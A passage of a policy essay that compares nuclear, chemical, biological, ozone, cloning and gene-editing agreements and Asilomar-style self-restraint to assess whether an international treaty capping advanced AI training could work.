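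People who credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons often point to forecasts from the early 1960s. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) recounts that in February 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within a decade. He named China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel had probably built one by the end of the decade. India exploded a device in 1974. South Africa later built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The other four countries never built any.

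A month after McNamara's memorandum, Kennedy publicly warned of even wider proliferation. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* quotes him as seeing a possibility that 15, 20 or 25 nations would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four nations had them when he spoke. Kennedy was trying to win support for a test ban, so he had a reason to stress the danger.

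The difference between the forecast of 25 nuclear-armed states and the actual nine is weak evidence of what the treaty achieved, because many forecasters assumed that countries able to build a bomb would build one. A private American study in 1960 listed 12 countries that could build one within five years. The British politician Denis Healey wrote that year that no country able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of proliferation* that the metaphor of "proliferation" has biased American experts' view of nuclear history since the 1960s.

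Official forecasts of how many countries would build nuclear weapons had also begun to fall before the treaty existed. In January 1966, two and a half years before it opened for signature, American intelligence thought India was the only country in a position to build them over the next several years. Forecasts rose again after India's test, and in 1975 the CIA named ten further countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, including Taiwan, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil and Spain. Only two of the ten, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build a bomb, and neither had joined the treaty when it did.

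American protection is probably the best alternative explanation for the restraint of rich countries. According to a 1960 intelligence estimate, European allies would do without nuclear weapons as long as they trusted the United States to defend them. In the 1970s the United States also used South Korea's and Taiwan's dependence on its protection to press them to stop work towards a bomb. Kincade, writing for a research institute of the US Air Force, thought that domestic political decisions mattered at least as much as outside controls. Argentina and Brazil fit his argument well, since they agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear plants, several years before either joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

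The treaty still played a role alongside these explanations. South Korea and Taiwan had both accepted it, so Washington could demand that they keep their promise, and inspectors could check whether they did. CSIS points out that no state has produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's safeguards, although several members tried. However, outsiders often stopped them. War ended Iraq's programme, and an Israeli air strike destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007. Sokolski (2021) stresses the treaty's failures, counting four nuclear-armed states outside it now and none in 1970, though Israel had probably built its first bomb by then. On balance, the treaty probably made bombs harder to build in secret and easier for powerful states to oppose, but it is very unlikely to have kept the number of nuclear-armed states at nine by itself.

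Other treaties show a similar mixture. In 1985 Congress ordered the US Army to destroy its ageing chemical weapons, 12 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, but also approved a new type. The US stopped producing that type in 1990 as part of a deal with the Soviet Union, while the convention was still being negotiated. On ozone, the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made about the same early cuts in CFCs out of self-interest, without the Montreal Protocol. That is plausible for rich countries in the late 1980s, but it does not explain why poorer countries later gave up CFCs entirely, with money from the protocol's fund.

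### Cloning without a treaty

Thirty years after the birth of Dolly the sheep, there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a human child. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, claimed to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Treaties can explain little of this restraint, because the UN's 2005 declaration on human cloning is not binding and few countries have joined the Council of Europe's protocol banning it.

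Danger is one explanation for why people have not cloned humans. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. When Chinese scientists cloned macaques in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to get two healthy monkeys. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many miscarriages, and some of the children born would probably be very sick. If danger is what has held people back, the lack of human cloning gives little reason to expect similar restraint with embryo editing, because base editing is already removing some of the risk.

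Demand for human cloning is also low. Some people pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog, but very few couples need cloning to have a child. If low demand explains the restraint on cloning, restraint on gene editing should be weaker, because editing could appeal to many more people.

Many countries prohibit cloning a child, but not all do. The United States has no federal statute against it, although the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt and some states forbid it. If national laws have prevented cloning, a treaty could help by extending the prohibition to countries that lack one. Stigma deters scientists even without a law, since anyone who cloned a child would probably lose colleagues, funding and reputation. But stigma depends on what people find repugnant, and they may object less to a genetic edit that prevents Huntington's disease than to cloning.

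China had rules against both cloning and heritable editing by 2003, and both carried a heavy stigma among scientists. Yet He Jiankui edited embryos that became children within six years of the first papers on CRISPR as an editing tool, while apparently nobody has cloned a child in thirty years. Since law and stigma were similar in the two cases, difficulty and demand more likely explain the difference. One experiment cannot settle the question, but it suggests that people who want to prevent edited children should not count on the restraint that has held for cloning.

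### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research without a treaty or even a law. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. They feared that altered microbes might escape and spread disease. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with a rule that riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories. For many experiments, researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The following year the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines for the work it funded.

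The biologists could pause some experiments because their field was small and funded mostly by public grants. The pause lasted only about seven months, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Genentech, the first big company in the field, was founded in 1976. Even Asilomar relied on more than goodwill, because funding agencies could enforce the later rules by withholding grants.

The meeting did not restrain the Soviet Union, whose scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. That programme went on to use genetic engineering to make microbes more dangerous. The organisers had left weapons off the agenda.

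Later attempts to repeat Asilomar had less success. In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, another of its organisers, joined other scientists in strongly discouraging heritable editing in people, but He Jiankui went ahead with it three years later. For AI, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in January 2017 and published principles asking developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, whose companies later competed fiercely. In March 2023 the institute asked developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading developer stopped. Those developers risked losing customers and their lead if they paused, while Berg's colleagues had risked little more than a delay in publishing.

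### Lessons others have drawn for AI

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons in five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the OPCW, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. For each, they described the purpose, powers, governance and at least one suspected or proven breach. They concluded that verification is essential, that rules must adapt quickly to new technology, and that states need some benefit from joining.

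The IAEA's board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the OPCW's council reserves places for countries with large chemical industries. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agency could similarly give the United States and China permanent seats or extra powers, while other regions elected the rest. They warn about requiring consensus, citing the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has blocked updates to the control lists and the other members have no formal way to expel it. They also think an agency would find it easier to hire good engineers if it did inspiring research as well as policing.

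Verification is probably essential for AI agreements, but these cases do not prove it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors partly because microbes are so hard to check, so it may have failed as much because of that difficulty as because it lacked inspectors. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Wasil and colleagues list the OPCW's power to make challenge inspections among the mechanisms that played a crucial role, but no state has ever requested one. Hoffman's team found no link between oversight and a treaty's success, though their evidence on security treaties is limited.

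The choice of cases may also mislead because all five arrangements concern security and all came into being. The Baruch Plan or the cloning talks would have shown why negotiations fail before there is anything to verify, and the Montreal Protocol would have shown how trade rules encourage countries to join. Evidence on inspections also comes mostly from nuclear agreements. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification since the Second World War, but only two major ones in other fields: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its members have since abandoned. Nuclear experience is more useful for counting AI chips than for testing AI models.

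Lamberth and Scharre draw on a longer history, including failures such as the medieval ban on crossbows and the limits on submarine warfare between the world wars. They say that whether an agreement works depends on how useful the weapon is and whether the rule is clear and verifiable, but they also stress how horrible the weapon seems and how few states need to agree. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that agreements are harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology and one defection tempts the others to defect too.

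That history is a better guide to military AI than to the training of general models. Several of the older successes limited only the use of a weapon. The Geneva Protocol let states keep stockpiles of gas, so they could comply and still be ready to retaliate. A cap on training would stop states from having the most capable systems at all. Governments also knew what gas did to soldiers when they banned its use in 1925, whereas nobody has seen what harm a superintelligence could cause. Horror may therefore create less support for a limit on AI, at least until a serious accident happens.

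### The agreements compared

The table sets the main agreements beside the proposals for heritable editing and advanced AI.

| Agreement | What it limits | Verification | Incentives | Private actors | Exit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons, except in five states | Accounting for material; inspections | Nuclear technology; neighbours' restraint | National licences and export controls | Three months' notice, with reasons | Nine nuclear-armed states; one withdrawal |
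| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals for hostile purposes | Declarations and inspections | Rivals disarm; easier chemical trade | Criminal law; plant inspections | 90 days' notice, with reasons | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria used gas as a member |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Microbes and toxins without a peaceful purpose | Voluntary reports only | Rivals' restraint | National law | Three months' notice, with reasons | Huge secret Soviet programme |
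| Montreal Protocol | Listed gases, on a timetable | National reports | Fund, extra time and trade limits | National controls; substitutes to sell | One year's notice, after four years | CFC production almost ended |
| Anti-doping convention | Listed drugs and methods in sport | Drug tests | Chance to host the Olympics | Sports rules and contracts | About six months' notice | Almost universal; doping continues |
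| UN cloning declaration | Some or all human cloning, depending on the reading | None | None | Left to national law | Not binding | No known cloned child |
| Heritable editing (proposed) | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Clinic records; DNA tests | Few on offer | Criminal law for clinics | Not specified in the 2002 draft | No global treaty; three edited children known |
| Advanced AI (proposed) | Mainly training above a compute cap | Chip counts and power meters, mostly untried | Rivals' restraint; access to chips | Monitored data centres | MIRI's draft: 12 months, after giving up chips | No treaty |

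How much states must give up explains much of the last column. Most governments could give up poison gas and CFCs because they had substitutes, and they would lose little by banning gene-edited babies today. However well it was drafted, a cap on AI training would require the leading countries to give up something they expect to bring them both wealth and military power.

A treaty's effect also depends on who would punish a breach. The United States could threaten South Korea and Taiwan because both depended on it, and parties to the Montreal Protocol could close their markets to countries outside it. Regulators in large medicine markets could put similar pressure on companies that edit embryos. A cap on AI would most restrain the United States and China, which are also the only countries strong enough to enforce it. Each would have to be ready to punish the other and to accept punishment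 itself.

Treaty breaches differ in how much time they leave other governments to respond. Enriching uranium or building a CFC factory usually takes long enough for them to find out and object. An edited embryo becomes a child within nine months, but most of the harm stays within one family for at least a generation. A large AI training run may take only weeks or months, and the finished model is easy to copy.
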